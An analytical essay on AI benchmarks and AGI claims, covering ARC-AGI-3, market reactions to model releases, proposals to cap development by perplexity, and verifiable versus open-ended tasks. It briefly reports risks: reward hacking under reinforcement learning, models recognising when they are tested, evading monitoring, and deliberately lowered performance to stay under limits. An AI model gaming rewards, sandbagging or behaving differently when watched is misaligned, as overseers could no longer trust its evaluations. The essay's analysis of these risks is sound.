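Someone who had read only the April post could reasonably suspect ARC Prize of changing its standard for AGI. In that post, ARC Prize said that AGI would mean learning like a human, and that a score of 100% would mean matching or beating the median human baseline on every level. When a model later came within a tenth of a point of 100%, ARC Prize stressed how little of the world the games cover, though this had been equally true in April.

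The record mostly supports ARC Prize, though. The April post also described the organisation's purpose as understanding the gap between what people and AI can learn, and promised further benchmarks. That gap changes as models improve, so measuring it requires new tests. According to Alberto, ARC Prize was already working on ARC-AGI-4 by July, when the best official score was still 7.8%, so it did not invent the need for a successor to explain away Astra's result.

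Its reasoning is also consistent, because a failure can disprove a claim of general ability even though success on one set of tasks cannot prove it. One of Alberto's readers compared this to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that tests can refute a scientific theory but never finally confirm it.

It is hard to know when to stop using this approach. Alberto asked whether anyone could speak of AGI while designers could still make another ARC benchmark that people find easy and models find impossible. Designers may keep finding a few such tasks for a long time, just as psychologists can find optical illusions that fool intelligent people. ARC Prize could make its next result easier to interpret by stating, before it tests any model on ARC-AGI-4, what it would conclude from a high score as well as from a low one.

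### Investors and expectations

Huang changed his criterion more than ARC Prize did. On 6 September he wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI, this time without mentioning a billion-dollar company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Fortune). The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, since Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained the model. Marcus and the researcher Miles Brundage had earlier listed ten things that a well-educated adult can do and that an AGI should also be able to do. One of them, mastering a new video game within hours, is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests, but others, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, are unrelated to it.

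When markets reopened two days after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, rose 2%, and Nvidia fell 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead. The price changes fit that explanation, but investors were responding to a new product, its reviews and several days of other news as well as to benchmark scores.

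The economist Basil Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so real rates should rise if investors expect AI to speed up growth. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have spoken of growth of 5% or 10% or more, which would imply real rates near 10%. Actual rates were far below that.

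Halperin also pointed to a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They found that long-term Treasury yields, the interest rates on US government debt, fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin interpreted this as a sign that the releases had disappointed investors. However, investors who worry about AI's risks may also buy government bonds, which would lower yields too. Halperin himself had mentioned this possibility when explaining why share prices are hard to interpret.

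This is weak evidence about benchmarks because Andrews and Farboodi studied model releases, which involve a price, a product and a publicity campaign as well as scores. A survey that Halperin helped run found that most groups, from ordinary people to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. Because the survey recorded only expectations, it cannot show whether benchmark scores had changed them.

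A cleaner test would use a case in which the score changed but the model did not. In a July experiment, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, so any reaction among investors would have been to the number or its explanation. To study opinion among the public or officials, a researcher could show two groups the same result, explain the scoring rule and human baseline to only one group, and ask both how capable they think the model is.

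### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree to limit development according to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in writing it has not seen before. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

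Pachocki's OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, for OpenAI's internal code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major new results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

Pachocki argued for perplexity because it can be used to compare models across generations, which is difficult with ordinary benchmarks. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and most current tests would have been pointless for GPT-2. He also argued that new abilities tend to appear as perplexity falls, although nobody can predict which ones, and he expected more of them between 0.68 and 0.70. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to pass a first limit until they reached a definite milestone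 in understanding and monitoring their models.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in a proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" but wanted companies to use it alongside other evaluations (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it.

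Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to solve problems and write code. The table shows OpenAI models that Kaplan used as examples, with figures from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

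| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It also would not have flagged o1, which passed OpenAI's specialists on GPQA Diamond with about the same loss as GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi noted that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's GPQA scores rose from 39% to 92% over that period.

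Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining and that companies' figures are hard to compare, an objection that Microsoft's AI chief also raised, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One reason the figures are hard to compare is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

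Kaplan also warned that loss is easy to game. A company near the limit could leave some useful text out of pretraining and teach the material afterwards, which would make the loss look worse without making the finished model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2, which gives some reason to worry about replacing pretraining with reinforcement learning. Kaplan cautioned that this trend is hard to interpret because newer models are better at recognising when someone is testing them.

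Kaplan's alternative would combine evidence from benchmark indexes for finished models, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and each company would wait for a time before using a new model to develop the next one.

Benchmark indexes would capture the progress from GPT-4o to o3, but companies could also game them. A company that wants a high score at a product launch would want a low one if a regulator limited scores. GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 scores in the two harnesses were 37 points apart, and a company close to a limit would have an incentive to report the lower one. A regulator would therefore need to specify the harness and budget in advance and check that the company was not deliberately lowering the model's performance.

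### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan point to a different limit on what scores can show. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They therefore urge governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient to AI's risks.

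If they are right, public claims will tend to exaggerate how much of people's work AI can do, because verifiable tasks are the easiest to turn into benchmarks. The ARC-AGI-3 games and the physics calculations that GPT-6 Astra solved almost perfectly are both verifiable. But when Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own staff's work that autumn, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

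The evidence that models perform differently on verifiable and open-ended tasks is stronger than the evidence that the difference is growing. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge whole freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months, partly because test conditions improved. Once models saturate the verifiable benchmarks, the gap in scores tends to shrink even if models are still improving faster at verifiable tasks. Comparing how long a person takes to do the verifiable and open-ended tasks that a model can complete would avoid this ceiling on scores.
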